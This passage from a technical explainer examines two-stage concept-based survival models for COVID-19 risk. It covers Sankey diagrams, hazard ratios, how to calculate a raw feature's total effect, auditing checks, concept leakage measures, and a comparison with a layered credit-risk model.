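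The names still have a large effect on how good an explanation seems. A language model compared 50 pairs of written explanations, each with one based on the dictionary and one based on ordinary feature attribution. It judged the dictionary-based explanation better at concept-level reasoning in 33 pairs and the other better in 15, with two ties. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, the dictionary no longer had a clear advantage.

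## Reading the route from raw inputs to the risk score

Zhou and colleagues published an interactive diagram that shows both stages of their COVID-19 models at once, from raw features to concepts and from concepts to risk.

### The Sankey diagram

A Sankey diagram joins columns of items with ribbons. Here the first column lists raw features, the second lists concepts, and the third lists the models. A ribbon from a raw feature to a concept represents a concept coefficient, and a ribbon that ends at a model represents a survival coefficient. Wider ribbons mean larger coefficients. Blue ribbons show positive coefficients, red ribbons show negative ones, and black ribbons mark the anchors. An auditor can follow the ribbon from the saline bolus to "inpatient" and see that the bolus raises the estimate of that concept.

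The online tool also holds much of the study's documentation. The paper refers readers to it for the list of 139 features, the exact definitions of the anchors and the concept coefficients, and prints only a few of those coefficients itself:

| Raw feature | Concept | Concept coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine for people aged 65 and over | Old age | 3.31 |
| Shortness of breath, recorded as an outpatient | Inpatient | 3.23 |
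| Sleep apnea | Obesity | 0.96 |
| Dexamethasone | Shortness of breath | 0.75 |
| Albuterol (an asthma drug) | Shortness of breath | 0.67 |

The Carnegie Mellon group behind the study still lists the paper on ACMI Lab's *Zachary Lipton* page, but it is unclear whether the tool remains online in late 2026. Without the tool, an outside auditor would have the survival coefficients but almost none of the first stage, and could not recalculate any patient's score.

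### Hazard ratios for the concepts

These are the hazard ratios in the model that uses only learned concepts. The last column gives their natural logarithms, which are the survival coefficients.

| Concept | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Survival coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 7.23 (5.43–9.62) | 1.98 |
| Old age | 2.54 (2.33–2.77) | 0.93 |
| Shortness of breath | 2.31 (2.14–2.49) | 0.84 |
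| Diabetes | 1.28 (1.16–1.41) | 0.25 |
| COPD | 1.22 (1.13–1.32) | 0.20 |
| Obesity | 1.22 (1.14–1.30) | 0.20 |
| Immunocompromised | 1.10 (1.04–1.16) | 0.10 |
| Fatigue | 1.08 (1.02–1.15) | 0.08 |
| Outpatient | 1.06 (0.80–1.42) | 0.06 |
| Hyperglycemia | 0.90 (0.81–1.00) | −0.11 |
| COVID-19 vaccination | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | −0.14 |
| Fever | 0.82 (0.75–0.90) | −0.20 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.74 (0.66–0.83) | −0.30 |
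| Cough | 0.58 (0.53–0.65) | −0.54 |

This list is easier to discuss with a clinician than the eleven raw features. It includes chronic diseases that the All Features model leaves out, and most of its items raise or lower the risk score as clinicians would expect, although fever and cough appear protective.

Each ratio compares a patient whose estimated probability is 1 with an otherwise identical patient whose probability is 0. Most patients without an anchor fall in between. If a patient's inpatient probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the hazard is multiplied by $7.23^{0.3}$, or about 1.8.

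"Inpatient" and "outpatient" are nearly opposites, so their coefficients are hard to estimate separately, which is probably why both intervals are so wide. An auditor should read the two coefficients together. A definite inpatient has about 6.8 times (7.23/1.06) the hazard of a definite outpatient who matches on the other concepts.

### The total effect of one raw feature

The table doesn't show what happens to the score when one item in the record changes. To find out, we have to follow the item through every concept it touches. Suppose feature $j$ changes from $a$ to $b$ and everything else in the record stays the same. The change in the log hazard is

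$$\Delta_j=\sum_k \beta_k\left[\hat c_k(x_j=b)-\hat c_k(x_j=a)\right]+\gamma_j(b-a)$$

As before, $\beta_k$ is the survival coefficient of concept $k$, $\hat c_k$ is its estimated probability, and $\gamma_j$ is the raw feature's own survival coefficient, which is zero in a concept-only model. The hazard is multiplied by $\exp(\Delta_j)$.

Each classifier's weighted sum of the raw features gives the log-odds $z$, and the logistic curve turns this into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the patient doesn't have the anchor, the procedure then divides this probability by $\delta$, the estimated share of patients with the concept who have the anchor. If the patient has the anchor, the result is set to 1.

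Dexamethasone has a coefficient of 0.75 in the shortness-of-breath classifier. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that a patient has log-odds of −1 for shortness of breath, or a probability of 0.27. A dexamethasone order raises the log-odds to −0.25 and the probability to 0.44. Before division by $\delta$, the log hazard therefore rises by 0.84 × 0.17, or 0.14, which multiplies the hazard by about 1.15. If $\delta$ were 0.6, the concept would change by 0.28 instead of 0.17, and the hazard would be multiplied by about 1.27.

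The same order has a different effect on patients with other starting points:

| Log-odds before the order | Probability before and after | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 1.02 |
| −1 | 0.27 → 0.44 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Any, with an anchor | 1 → 1 | 1.00 |

No single hazard ratio for dexamethasone exists in this model. In the All Features model there is one, 1.91, and it applies to everyone.

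The outpatient record of shortness of breath has a larger effect on the risk score, by a less obvious route. It is probably an anchor for the shortness-of-breath concept, and it also has a coefficient of 3.23 in the inpatient classifier. Suppose a patient starts with a shortness-of-breath probability of 0.27 and inpatient log-odds of −3. If the record is an anchor, it sets the shortness-of-breath probability to 1, which multiplies the hazard by 1.84. It also raises the inpatient probability from 0.05 to 0.56, which multiplies the hazard by another 2.74. Together these multiply the hazard by about 5, and more than half of the increase in the log hazard comes through "inpatient". If the inpatient log-odds had started at −6, the change in "inpatient" would have multiplied the hazard by only 1.12. An auditor who looked up shortness of breath in the table of hazard ratios would find 2.31 and might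 assume that the record could not have a larger effect than that.

$\Delta_j$ measures how the model responds to a changed record, not how the patient would respond to a drug. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction for concepts. Swelling might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling could then improve its prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not affect the arthritis. The formula also allows combinations that hardly occur, such as a saline drip for someone who was never in hospital, so it's best to compare records that real patients could have.

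### Why ribbon widths don't combine

Sankey diagrams usually show quantities such as energy or money, so the total width entering a box equals the total width leaving it. Coefficients don't balance this way. The ribbon from dexamethasone to shortness of breath represents 0.75 units of log-odds, while the ribbon from shortness of breath to the concept-only model represents 0.84 units of log hazard for a change in probability from 0 to 1. Because the units differ, the sum of the two numbers has no meaning.

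Multiplying them gives too large an effect. The product is 0.63, which would multiply the hazard by 1.87, compared with 1.15 in the worked example. The logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5, and even there a small step in log-odds changes the probability by only a quarter as much. The size of the effect along this path, before the division by $\delta$, is therefore at most a quarter of the product. Here that limit is 0.157, which would multiply the hazard by 1.17.

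Paths from the same input can also cancel. Suppose a high glucose reading raises a patient's diabetes estimate by 0.3 and the hyperglycemia estimate by 0.7. Diabetes adds 0.25 × 0.3 to the log hazard and hyperglycemia subtracts 0.11 × 0.7, so the patient's score barely changes, even though the diagram would show two blue ribbons leaving glucose. For a patient with a diabetes code, the diabetes estimate is already 1, so only the hyperglycemia path is active and the high reading lowers the predicted hazard by about 7%.

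The widest ribbon can have almost no effect on the risk score. The largest concept coefficient in the paper is 3.31, for the flu vaccine in the old-age classifier. About 33.7% of the test patients had an anchor for old age, and 34.4% of the whole cohort were 60 or older, so the anchor is probably an age of at least 60. Doctors give this vaccine only to people aged 65 and over. If so, nearly everyone who receives it would already have an old-age value of 1, which the vaccine could not raise. The coefficient shows what the classifier learned about old people, but it would hardly ever change a score through this concept.

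Readers also need to interpret the colours carefully, because the sign of a path is the product of two signs. A raw feature with a red ribbon to "cough" makes cough less likely, and since cough has a negative survival coefficient, the feature raises the predicted risk. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* describes a worse version of this problem in networks that analyse gene activity. Nothing fixes the direction of their hidden nodes, so the sign of a node's weight can differ at random between training runs on the same data. The anchors prevent this in the COVID-19 models, where a higher value for "diabetes" always means that the classifier predicts a higher probability of diabetes.

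Some methods ignore the signs of the weights and use only their sizes. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a chemistry paper, drew its network as a neural interpretation diagram, in which the thickness and shading of the lines show the size and direction of the weights. It then ranked the inputs with Garson's algorithm. For each hidden node, the algorithm multiplies the two weights along every path, ignores the signs, and calculates each input's share of the total. It then adds up each input's shares over the hidden nodes. Because the signs are ignored, two paths from the same input that cancel each other both add to its importance. If the network has a single output, the weight from the hidden node to the output also drops out, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share. Used on the concept-only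 model, the algorithm would therefore give "fatigue", with a hazard ratio of 1.08, as much influence on the ranking as "inpatient", with 7.23.

A diagram for one patient could avoid most of these problems. The ribbon from each concept to the score would show $\beta_k$ times the difference between this patient's estimate and a reference patient's, and those widths would add up to the difference in log hazard. The logistic curve would still keep the ribbons from raw features to concepts from adding up exactly, but Shapley values could divide each concept's change among the features. *InTraVisTo* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models, drawing how much each part of the network contributes as it processes a particular text. Its Sankey diagram shows only the last five of 32 layers, and the paper acknowledges that complex patterns often make it hard to read. The COVID-19 models have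 only two stages, but a diagram of a classifier with over a hundred inputs could be just as cluttered.

### Why the inpatient ratio falls when raw features join the model

When Zhou and colleagues gave the Cox model all 139 raw features as well as the concepts, it kept three concepts and four raw features:

| Input | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Hazard ratio with concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient (concept) | 2.31 (2.09–2.56) | 7.23 |
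| Shortness of breath (concept) | 1.72 (1.58–1.88) | 2.31 |
| Dexamethasone injection | 1.54 (1.42–1.68) | – |
| Acetaminophen tablet | 1.47 (1.34–1.62) | – |
| Old age (concept) | 1.34 (1.25–1.44) | 2.54 |
| Saline, intravenous solution | 1.33 (1.23–1.44) | – |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 1.05 (1.01–1.10) | – |

In the concept-only model, "inpatient" has a hazard ratio of 7.23 and is the main way to represent everything that distinguishes hospital patients, including how intensively staff are treating them. In the mixed model, the drug orders represent part of that directly, so the lower hazard ratio of 2.31 for "inpatient" does not mean that being in hospital is less dangerous. The hazard ratios for dexamethasone, acetaminophen and saline multiply to 3.0, and multiplying that by 2.31 gives about 7.0, close to the original 7.23. The near match may be partly luck, since the other coefficients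 changed too, but it suggests that the concept-only model treats a typical inpatient much as the mixed model treats an inpatient receiving all three drugs. The models differ more on an inpatient with none of these orders.

The Lasso's shrinkage could also explain part of the drop, because Zhou and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each model. The mixed model has half as many inputs as the concept-only model, which may indicate a stronger penalty. Refitting each model on its selected inputs, without a penalty, would show how much of the drop comes from shrinkage.

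The mixed model also makes the total effect of a drug harder to read. Dexamethasone directly multiplies the hazard by 1.54. For the patient with log-odds of −1 for shortness of breath, it multiplies the hazard by another 1.10 through that concept, so the total is about 1.69 before any division by $\delta$. The total also changes if dexamethasone has a coefficient in the inpatient classifier.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

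The interval for shortness of breath in the concept-only model is narrow, 2.14 to 2.49, but the input is itself an estimate with errors. If the researchers had trained the classifier on another sample of patients, its coefficients would be somewhat different, and so would $\delta$. The interval may or may not allow for this, depending on how they calculated it.

Zhou and colleagues say they calculated the intervals for the C-index by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many new samples drawn from the test patients. They don't say how they obtained the intervals for the hazard ratios. The upper limit for "inpatient" is 1.33 times the estimate, and the estimate is 1.33 times the lower limit. The other intervals are symmetric in the same way, apart from rounding. The standard formula produces this pattern because it adds an amount to the coefficient and subtracts the same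 amount from it before exponentiating. The software package they used, lifelines, supplies standard errors and intervals for every Cox model it fits. The hazard ratio intervals therefore probably come straight from the Cox stage, which treats each concept value as an exact measurement. They would then leave out the uncertainty in the concept classifiers and in $\delta$.

The omission matters for the total effect of a raw feature. In the dexamethasone example, the published interval for the survival coefficient alone gives a factor between 1.14 and 1.17. If the concept coefficient of 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95, that alone would widen the range to between 1.11 and 1.20.

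Repeating the entire procedure would give a better interval. The researchers would resample the training patients, retrain all the classifiers, re-estimate each $\delta$, refit the penalized Cox model, and record each raw feature's total effect for the same few example patients. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the results would reflect random error in both stages. It would not reveal a systematic error, such as a method that always estimates $\delta$ too low, because that error would be present in every repetition.

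### How many numbers an auditor has to read

The concept-only model has 14 survival coefficients. Each corresponds to a classifier with up to 138 concept coefficients, because at least one of the 139 features is an anchor that the classifier is not allowed to use.

| Model | Survival coefficients | Concept coefficients, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Features | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Concepts plus all features | 7 | 3 × 138 = 414 | 421 |
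| Learned concepts only | 14 | 14 × 138 = 1,932 | 1,946 |

Each classifier also has a constant and its own $\delta$. Some concepts have several anchors, which slightly reduces the number of coefficients. Most of the remaining coefficients are nonzero because ordinary logistic regression rarely sets one to exactly zero.

The concept-only model therefore takes the longest of the three to check in full, although its top layer is the easiest to discuss. The mixed model needs less than a quarter as much reading because it uses only three concepts. An auditor could save time by reading only the ten largest coefficients in each classifier, which would be 140 numbers for the concept-only model. This would catch a strong proxy such as a saline drip but could miss the combined effect of many weak ones. For example, if 30 items in a patient's record each add 0.05 to the log-odds of shortness of breath,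 together they add 1.5, twice as much as dexamethasone does.

The total-effect formula lets the auditor work in a more efficient order. A program can calculate $\Delta_j$ for every raw feature in every test patient and list the features whose effects are largest or change sign between patients. The auditor can then trace those features through the diagram. This part of the audit therefore starts from a list of raw features, the same kind of list that the All Features model provides without extra calculation.

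### When two layers amount to one

The extra layer might at least let the model represent something that a raw-feature model cannot. It doesn't if both stages are linear. Suppose each concept is a weighted sum of the raw features, $\hat c_k=a_k+\sum_j w_{kj}x_j$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$\text{score}=\sum_k\beta_k a_k+\sum_j\left(\sum_k\beta_k w_{kj}+\gamma_j\right)x_j$$

The expression in brackets is a single number for each raw feature, its total coefficient. If insulin has a weight of 0.5 in a diabetes concept with a survival coefficient of 0.4, and a weight of 0.1 in a kidney concept with a coefficient of 0.3, its total coefficient is 0.20 + 0.03, or 0.23. A Cox model on raw features with the same totals would rank patients in the same order as the concept model and predict the same survival for each patient, because the baseline hazard absorbs the constant. Doubling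 every weight in the diabetes concept and halving its survival coefficient would leave the score unchanged, so survival data can't determine the size of a linear concept's hazard ratio.

The linear concept layer still adds names and constraints. Once the classifiers are fixed, 14 survival coefficients determine all 139 raw totals. A raw-feature model without a penalty has no such constraint, so it will always fit the training data at least as well. The constraint can improve predictions only for new patients, by preventing the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

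Koh and colleagues worked out how much it could help in an idealised case with linear relationships and true concept labels. They compared the excess error of the two approaches, meaning the error beyond what the best possible model would make. With $k$ concepts and $d$ raw features, and a very large number of training examples,

$$\frac{\text{excess error with concepts}}{\text{excess error without}}\le 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{v_Y}{v_Y+v_C}$$

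Here $v_Y$ and $v_C$ are the variances of the noise in the outcome and in the concepts. With 14 concepts and 139 features, $k/d$ is about 0.1. If the concepts have a tenth as much noise as the outcome, the concept model has at most 18% of the excess error. If they have equal noise, the limit is 55%. These figures don't transfer to the COVID-19 data, which have censored outcomes and no true concept labels. They also assume that the outcome depends on the raw features only through the listed concepts. Still, they show that an advantage could come from the information in the concept labels.

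The COVID-19 models don't reduce exactly to a single weighted sum of the raw features, because the logistic curve and the anchors come between the two stages. The curve makes the effect of each raw feature depend on the others, as in the dexamethasone example. This matters less for patients with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the curve is fairly straight. An auditor could measure how much it matters overall by fitting a weighted sum of the 139 features to the model's scores. If the fit is nearly perfect, 139 coefficients describe the model almost as well as 1,946 do.

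Passing log-odds to the second stage instead of probabilities would remove the curve. A logistic regression's log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs, so without the anchors and the division by $\delta$, the COVID-19 score would become a linear model. Koh and colleagues passed log-odds to a linear second stage in their bird classifier, but that model stayed nonlinear because its first stage was a deep image network. When they tried probabilities in the jointly trained version, the share of misidentified birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting the concepts worked better. A person can enter 0 or 1 as a probability, but log-odds have no natural value for "no" or "yes", so the researchers had to use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training values.

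### A credit score designed to be read in layers

A model for home-equity loans shows how a different design can simplify the route. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public challenge to build an explainable model from about 10,000 anonymised loan applications. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, responded with what they call a two-layer additive risk model. They divided its 23 features into ten groups, or subscales, of one to four features each. "Trade Open Time", for instance, contains three features about the length of an applicant's credit history. Each subscale produces its own probability of default, and the second layer combines the ten:

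$$r_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\in P_k}f_p(x_p)\Big),\qquad r=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k\alpha_k r_k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0$$

$P_k$ is the group of features in subscale $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the subscale's weight, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each $f_p$ is a table of points. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an external risk estimate, for which higher values are better. An applicant with a value of 33 gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81, and loses 1.094 for having a value at all, which gives a total of 1.799. An applicant with a value of 73 is below only the last two thresholds and gets 0.269. Since the points for the thresholds can't be negative, a better value can never increase the predicted risk.

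Every feature belongs to exactly one subscale, so its total effect is a single term, $\alpha_k$ times the change in $r_k$, which no other path can cancel. The two logistic curves make the size of the effect depend on the applicant's other features, but its sign never changes for features with a required direction. The interactive display uses colour to show each subscale's contribution to one applicant's score, and clicking on a subscale opens the full calculation. This display is closer to what an auditor needs than one whose ribbons represent coefficients.

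The display's short explanations are less reliable. To list the main reasons for a decision, the program multiplies each subscale's output by its weight, keeps the top two subscales, and picks the two largest factors in each. For a demonstration applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, "Delinquency" ranked first with 1.973 points and "Trade Open Time" second with 1.947. In the 2018 version, two of the four reasons were that the applicant's average account age was at most 48 months and that it was at most 69 months, so the second added no information to the first.

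The ranking also doesn't compare the applicant with others. Suppose one subscale has a weight of 2 and an output of 0.5 for both this applicant and the average one. A second has a weight of 1.5 and an output of 0.6 for this applicant, but 0.2 for the average one. The first contributes 1.0 points and the second 0.9, so the program ranks the first higher, even though this applicant is average on it. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) rebuilt the model and compared which features rank highest under this method, Shapley values and a causal score. Explanations that multiply concept estimates by survival coefficients have the same weakness, and a hospital could check them in a similar way.

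The second layer hardly changed accuracy. Averaged over ten test sets, the two-layer model had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.805 for a single-layer version and 0.801 for logistic regression on the same thresholds. These differences are much smaller than the variation between test sets, about 0.025. The layer's benefit was that it divided the model into parts that a person can read separately. FICO's experts gave the system an award, but they didn't measure whether people found more errors with it.

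Chen and colleagues trained each subscale to predict default, so "Delinquency" means the risk of default predicted from the delinquency features, and an auditor can verify the name by reading the list of features. The "diabetes" classifier in the COVID-19 models, by contrast, has to find unrecorded cases from other evidence in the record, and much of that evidence is relevant to several concepts. Insulin is a sign of both diabetes and high blood sugar, and dexamethasone suggests both breathing problems and a hospital stay. Assigning each feature to one concept would make the routes to the risk score simpler, but it would deprive the other concepts of useful evidence.

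A compromise would let features serve several concepts but limit each classifier to a short list of features that clinicians have approved. With ten features per concept, the concept-only model would have 140 concept coefficients instead of up to 1,932, and a saline drip could affect the diabetes estimate only if a clinician had put it on the diabetes list. However, the classifiers would probably recognise fewer of the unrecorded cases.

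## Checking that a concept means what its name says

An auditor who traces a patient's score back to "diabetes 0.8" still has to find out whether that number reflects whether the patient has diabetes. The auditor can read patients' charts, compare the concept's prevalence with outside figures, review the classifier's largest coefficients, and replace the estimates with true values, but each of these checks misses some faults.

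### Reading a sample of charts

The most direct check is for a clinician to read the full charts of some patients and decide whether each patient has the concept. Most of the effort should go to patients without an anchor, since those with one need little review. For obesity, a reviewer could read 100 charts from the 2,157 new positives and 100 from the roughly 6,800 patients without an anchor whose estimated probability was below 0.5.

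Suppose 60 of the first 100 and 20 of the second 100 are obese. Then about 1,290 of the new positives are obese, and the classifier has missed about 1,360 other obese patients. Adding the 433 anchored patients gives about 3,080 obese patients, a third of the test set. This also gives a direct estimate of $\delta$, the share of obese patients who have the anchor, as 433 out of 3,080, or 14%. The auditor can compare this with the value the researchers used. These figures are rough because the samples are small; the 60%, for example, has a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%.

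A chart review can only check a concept against what was recorded. Reviewers can confirm obesity from height and weight, but they can't identify a patient with a cough if the ward staff never noted it. The review also can't show whether an estimate carries information beyond the concept it is named for. A diabetes classifier could put every patient on the correct side of 0.5 and still give higher values to diabetics on a ward than to other diabetics.

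### Comparing the total with outside figures

In the test set, 4.6% of patients had an anchor for obesity and the classifier flagged another 23.0%, for a total of about 28%. The national figure is higher, at around 40% of adults, but the gap isn't alarming because 9.1% of the cohort were under 20 and one provider's patients may differ from the national population. The provider's own height and weight records for patients of the same ages would make a better comparison.

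This check can detect a concept that is far too common or too rare, but it can't show whether the classifier picked the right people. Errors can also cancel out. If $\delta$ is too small, as the recall figures suggest for obesity, every unanchored patient's probability is too high, which could hide that the classifier misses many obese patients.

Counting patients above 0.5 can also misstate how common a concept is. If 1,000 patients each have a probability of 0.4, the count is zero, although about 400 of them should have the concept. The Cox model uses the probabilities themselves, so the auditor should compare their average with the outside figure.

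Some concepts allow a stricter test, using known dates. Zhou and colleagues report anchors for COVID-19 vaccination in 20.1% of the test patients and new positives in another 22.7%. The study period began in January 2020, but the United States didn't authorise a COVID-19 vaccine until December 2020. Apart from a few trial volunteers, nobody who tested positive for the virus before then had been vaccinated, so nearly every new positive among these patients is a mistake. An auditor could count these mistakes without reviewing patient charts.

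### Reviewing the largest coefficients

Zhou and colleagues found that the features with the largest coefficients in a concept classifier often weren't the first that come to mind, but still fitted clinical intuition. Sleep apnea has the largest coefficient for obesity, for example, and excess weight often causes it. Reviewing the coefficients this way can catch an obvious proxy, such as a saline drip with a large coefficient for obesity.

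This check is less reliable when the reviewer sees the coefficient first and then looks for a reason. For example, an outpatient record of shortness of breath has the second-largest coefficient in the inpatient classifier, and the researchers suggest that outpatients with this symptom are at high risk of becoming inpatients. That is plausible, but "inpatient" is supposed to describe where the patient is now. If the explanation is right, the concept partly measures the risk of getting worse, which is what the whole score is meant to predict.

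The test would be fairer if clinicians wrote down which features they expect, and the sign of each coefficient, before seeing any results. The auditor could also insert a few coefficients from another concept's classifier and see whether the clinicians object. Clinicians would still miss a bias made up of many small coefficients.

### Replacing estimates with true values

The first three checks test the concept alone, while a concept intervention tests how the score uses it. The auditor takes patients whose charts a clinician has reviewed, replaces the estimated concepts with the reviewed values, and recalculates the risk. If the estimates measure what their names describe, this should make the predictions better, or at least no worse.

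Parisini and colleagues measure this with an intervention score. They train an outcome model on the true concepts, replace all the tested model's concepts with their true values, and subtract the tested model's accuracy from the outcome model's. A score of zero means the two models are equally accurate with true concepts. In one comparison, two models that classified pictures of coloured shapes both got essentially every concept and every answer right. One scored zero, but the other scored 0.674, so its accuracy with true concepts was 67 percentage points below the outcome model's. Its predicted concept values were always on the correct side of 0.5, but its answers depended on their exact decimals, which were lost when the true values replaced them.

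Parisini and colleagues treat a bad result in an ordinary concept bottleneck model as proof of leakage, but they warn that a good result doesn't rule it out. In the COVID-19 score, a bad result could also come from a wrong $\delta$. If the diabetes probabilities are too high, replacing them with true values lowers their average, so the predicted risks fall even without leakage.

Intervening on a single patient can also help check whether a concept means what its name says. Suppose an inpatient has an estimated cough probability of 0.4, and a doctor who has heard the cough changes it to 1. The survival coefficient for cough is negative, so the model multiplies the patient's hazard by $0.58^{0.6}$, or 0.72. Confirming a symptom of COVID-19 has therefore lowered the patient's predicted hazard of severe COVID-19 by 28%.

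### Why fever and cough look protective

In the concept-only model, fever has a hazard ratio of 0.82 and cough has 0.58, so the model gives a patient with both less than half the hazard of an otherwise identical patient with neither. Zhou and colleagues call this surprising. They found that staff recorded the two symptoms most reliably for outpatients, and concluded that the concepts may also carry some information about outpatient status.

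A hypothetical hospital shows how that could happen. It has 1,000 outpatients and 1,000 inpatients, and half of each group has a cough. Staff record 60% of the outpatients' coughs but only 10% of the inpatients'. Whether or not they cough, 5% of outpatients and 30% of inpatients develop severe disease. Of the 350 patients with a recorded cough, 300 are outpatients, so only 30 of the 350 (8.6%) develop severe disease, compared with 320 of the other 1,650 patients (19.4%).

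As in the earlier example of frequent and rare clinic visitors, learning the concept doesn't fix this. Even with the correct $\delta$, outpatients would get a cough probability of 86% and inpatients 14%, when the true figure is 50% for both, so the "cough" concept would mostly measure whether someone is an outpatient. The real study could contain a large error of this kind, because 68% of the patients it counts as having a cough, and 80% of those it counts as having a fever, have no record of the symptom.

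But the Cox model already contains the concepts "inpatient" and "outpatient". This explanation therefore works only if the cough estimate reflects something about the setting that those two concepts miss, such as how closely staff were watching the patient.

Other explanations are consistent with the concept measuring cough. The model also includes shortness of breath, so the coefficient for cough reflects the difference in risk between patients who match on breathlessness, and a cough without breathlessness may be a sign of a milder infection. The definition of the event could also matter, since it includes any admission to intensive care. Some inpatients may have tested positive in routine screening and then gone to intensive care because of a heart attack or an operation. Someone in hospital with a cough might really be at lower risk than these patients.

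An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by reviewing charts for cough in both settings, then fitting the model separately to inpatients and outpatients, using the chart review findings instead of the estimates. If cough still looked protective within each group, uneven recording would not be the main reason.

The interactive diagram probably played little part in exposing the problem, which showed up as two hazard ratios below 1 in an ordinary table. Zhou and colleagues credit the diagram with a different finding, that some features in the All Features model are also inputs to the concepts. They say only that they explained fever and cough "upon inspection". The diagram could support their explanation if it showed a ribbon from the place of the test to "cough". But the diagram shows coefficients, while the decisive evidence is how often staff recorded a cough in each setting,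 which can be found with a simple count.

The concept names did help, because clinicians have expectations about coughs and notice a coefficient that contradicts them. But an error that fits their expectations can go unnoticed. If staff recorded obesity mainly for inpatients, the uneven recording would raise its hazard ratio, and nobody would have a reason to investigate because the published value of 1.22 looks reasonable to a clinician. An auditor should therefore compare recording rates across settings for every concept, including those with the expected sign.

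### Defining concept leakage

If Zhou and colleagues are right about cough, its estimate carries information that the true concept would not, which is called concept leakage. Researchers define leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain an outcome $y$ is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.65 bits for severe COVID-19, which 16.8% of patients in the cohort had. The mutual information $I(c,y)$ is the average amount by which knowing $c$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$.

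Parisini and colleagues use these quantities to define two scores. The concepts-task leakage score measures information about the outcome:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the true concept and $\hat c_i$ is its estimate. If knowing who really has diabetes removes 2% of the uncertainty about severe disease, and the diabetes estimate removes 5%, the score is 0.03. The interconcept leakage score measures information about other concepts:

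$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\{0,\ r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-r(c_i,c_j)\},\qquad r(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the information that two concepts share, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

True concepts can be related, as obesity and diabetes are, so the interconcept score counts only how much more strongly the estimates are related than the true concepts. In the invented hospital, coughs are equally common in both settings, so the true concepts "cough" and "outpatient" are unrelated. Their estimates are strongly related, so the score would be high.

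The concepts-task score can miss leakage in a poor classifier. A diabetes estimate might lose some of the information that true diabetes carries about the outcome but gain the same amount from the patient's drug orders, and the score would then be zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring $I(y;\hat c\mid c)$, the information the estimates add about the outcome when the true concepts are already known. They train one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another from the true concepts plus the estimates, then compare their errors. In tests on artificial data, the measure generally fell as leakage fell, but it sometimes came out negative, which the real quantity cannot be.

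A survival version of this check would be simple to build. The auditor would fit a Cox model to chart-reviewed concepts, then add the learned estimates of the same concepts and see whether the fit improves on new patients. Some of the improvement could be harmless, because a diabetes estimate might be higher for people with severe diabetes, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record severity.

All three measures require true concept values, which the COVID-19 data don't include. An auditor can't calculate any of the measures for that study without a chart review.

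### How leakage gets in

Joint training encourages leakage because it optimises concepts partly to predict the outcome. Suppose a model assigns a diabetes probability of 0.99 to diabetics who are likely to become severely ill and 0.90 to other diabetics. Both values are above 0.5, so both groups are still classified correctly. In SurvCBM, for example, predicting 0.90 instead of 0.99 raises the concept loss by only about 0.095. If the distorted values reduce the outcome loss by more than that, after weighting, training will favour them.

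Encoding extra information in the concept values helps a model's predictions most when the list of concepts leaves out something important. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows this with three independent yes-or-no concepts and an outcome that is positive when at least two of them are. Someone who knows only two concepts can predict the outcome correctly 75% of the time, because they know it when the two agree and have to guess when they disagree. A network trained on the two true concepts reached that 75%, with an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, rather than the 0.5 expected of independent concepts.

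Parisini and colleagues give a clinical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

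Training the concepts first removes this incentive but not the leakage. In another experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls*, the task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the images included no fours or fives, so the true concept values were useless and accuracy should have been 50%. The second stage reached 69% using the estimated values.

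It could do so because a probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others, and these small differences helped separate odd digits from even ones. The paper's next experiment used concepts with no meaning, made by dividing the images with random boundaries. The table shows the accuracy on the odd-or-even task.

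| Number of random concepts | With yes-or-no values | With estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding the concepts to yes or no reduces leakage, but a large set of them can still carry unintended information. Good predictions also aren't evidence that the concepts match their names, since ten meaningless concepts were enough to reach 83%.

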